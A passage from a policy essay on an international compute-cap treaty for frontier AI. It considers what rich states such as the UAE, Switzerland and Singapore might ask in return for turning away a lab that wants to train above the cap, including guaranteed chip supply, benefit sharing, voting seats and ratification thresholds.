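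### What a rich state might ask for

A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would mean little to governments that already manage huge investments. They would care more about things that money can't reliably buy.

The first term that could attract small states is access to chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests making access to computing resources conditional on taking part, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member state would probably want a promise that the United States couldn't cut off its chips unilaterally. G42's exemption runs out in April 2027 and Singapore lost its exemption within days, so both have reason to value such a promise.

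The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons. The UAE contributed $10 million to it. An AI agreement could guarantee its members a supply of chips in a similar way, but a stockpile would work less well for chips because they would soon be outdated. Members of the agreement could instead reserve part of each year's chip production, or rent out computing power from data centres in several countries. They would need to monitor how buyers used the chips or computing power, since buyers could use either to train a model above the agreement's cap.

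A state might also want a share of whatever a joint project produced. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) only commits members to work together on ways to share the benefits of safe AI. A state that feared dependence would want a firmer commitment, such as guaranteed use of the best model for its hospitals, companies and government. Members could provide this over a network without sharing the weights. The state would still depend on whoever ran the servers, so it might ask for a copy of the model on its own soil, which would increase the risk of theft. If the agreement only capped compute, there would be no joint project, and members would have less to offer.

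A Gulf state that hosted one of the project's data centres could get much of what it wanted from the lab, including the rent, without provoking sanctions. But the members would want to spread the project over several countries, so that neither a host government nor an Iranian attack could stop it.

Scher and colleagues mention that the main powers could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, so that others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Switzerland and Singapore have too little spare electricity for very large sites but might suit smaller ones. The two countries could also host the headquarters, the testing body or the talks.

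The major powers would probably be least willing to share votes. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Trager and colleagues describe alternatives such as weighted voting and permanent seats for some states, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agreement could reserve a few seats for states that have many chips but no frontier lab. Those states could vote on budgets and chip supplies but not veto an emergency measure.

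All these rewards could encourage states to show interest in hosting labs just to get a better offer from members. Members could reduce this incentive by basing the rewards on published criteria, such as installed computing capacity, rather than on a state's threats to host labs. But a state could then buy more chips to qualify, so members would have to count only the capacity it had on some earlier date.

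### An offer made before the lab writes

Suppose the negotiators approach the UAE two years before the cap takes effect. They offer it a gigawatt-scale site for the joint project, a protected supply of chips and a seat with limited voting rights. In return, the UAE promises not to give a legal seat, residence or computing power to anyone who plans to train above the cap. It also opens its large clusters to inspectors, including the clusters of government agencies, whose chips BIS doesn't currently license.

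In the earlier example, hosting the lab was worth $3 billion a year, so membership benefits worth the same amount removed the reason to host it. If the project's site earned the UAE $3 billion a year after costs, the site alone would match that amount, and the chips and the vote would add to the deal's value. But the lab could raise its bid by offering shares in the company or a copy of the model. The UAE would then have to decide how much it trusted Washington and Beijing to keep their promises.

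The UAE would have good reason to be cautious, because both governments could change their minds once the lab had gone elsewhere. The agreement could protect the UAE by releasing it from its promises if the governments cut off its chip supply, and by letting it keep the chips it had already bought. These terms would make the deal more attractive to the UAE but reduce the members' leverage over it.

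Switzerland's government might want to join but need about three years to ratify. Swiss law allows the government to apply a treaty provisionally in urgent cases, as it did with the 2010 treaty on UBS accounts. The members could also copy a clause from the Montreal Protocol that lets them trade normally with a non-party that obeys the rules. Switzerland would then keep its access to chips while it ratified, provided it turned the lab away. Singapore could use the same clause if it wanted to wait for approval by the UN Security Council.

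If the UAE, Singapore and Switzerland all joined, the departing lab would concentrate on Saudi Arabia, which could then demand more from both sides. The members would therefore do better to negotiate with all four states together. They could also delay the cap until enough states had joined. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. An AI agreement could require ratification by states with, say, 95 per cent of the world's AI chips. A lab would then have few places to go, but any state with more than 5 per cent of the chips could block the cap by not ratifying, and labs could keep training larger models until the cap took effect.
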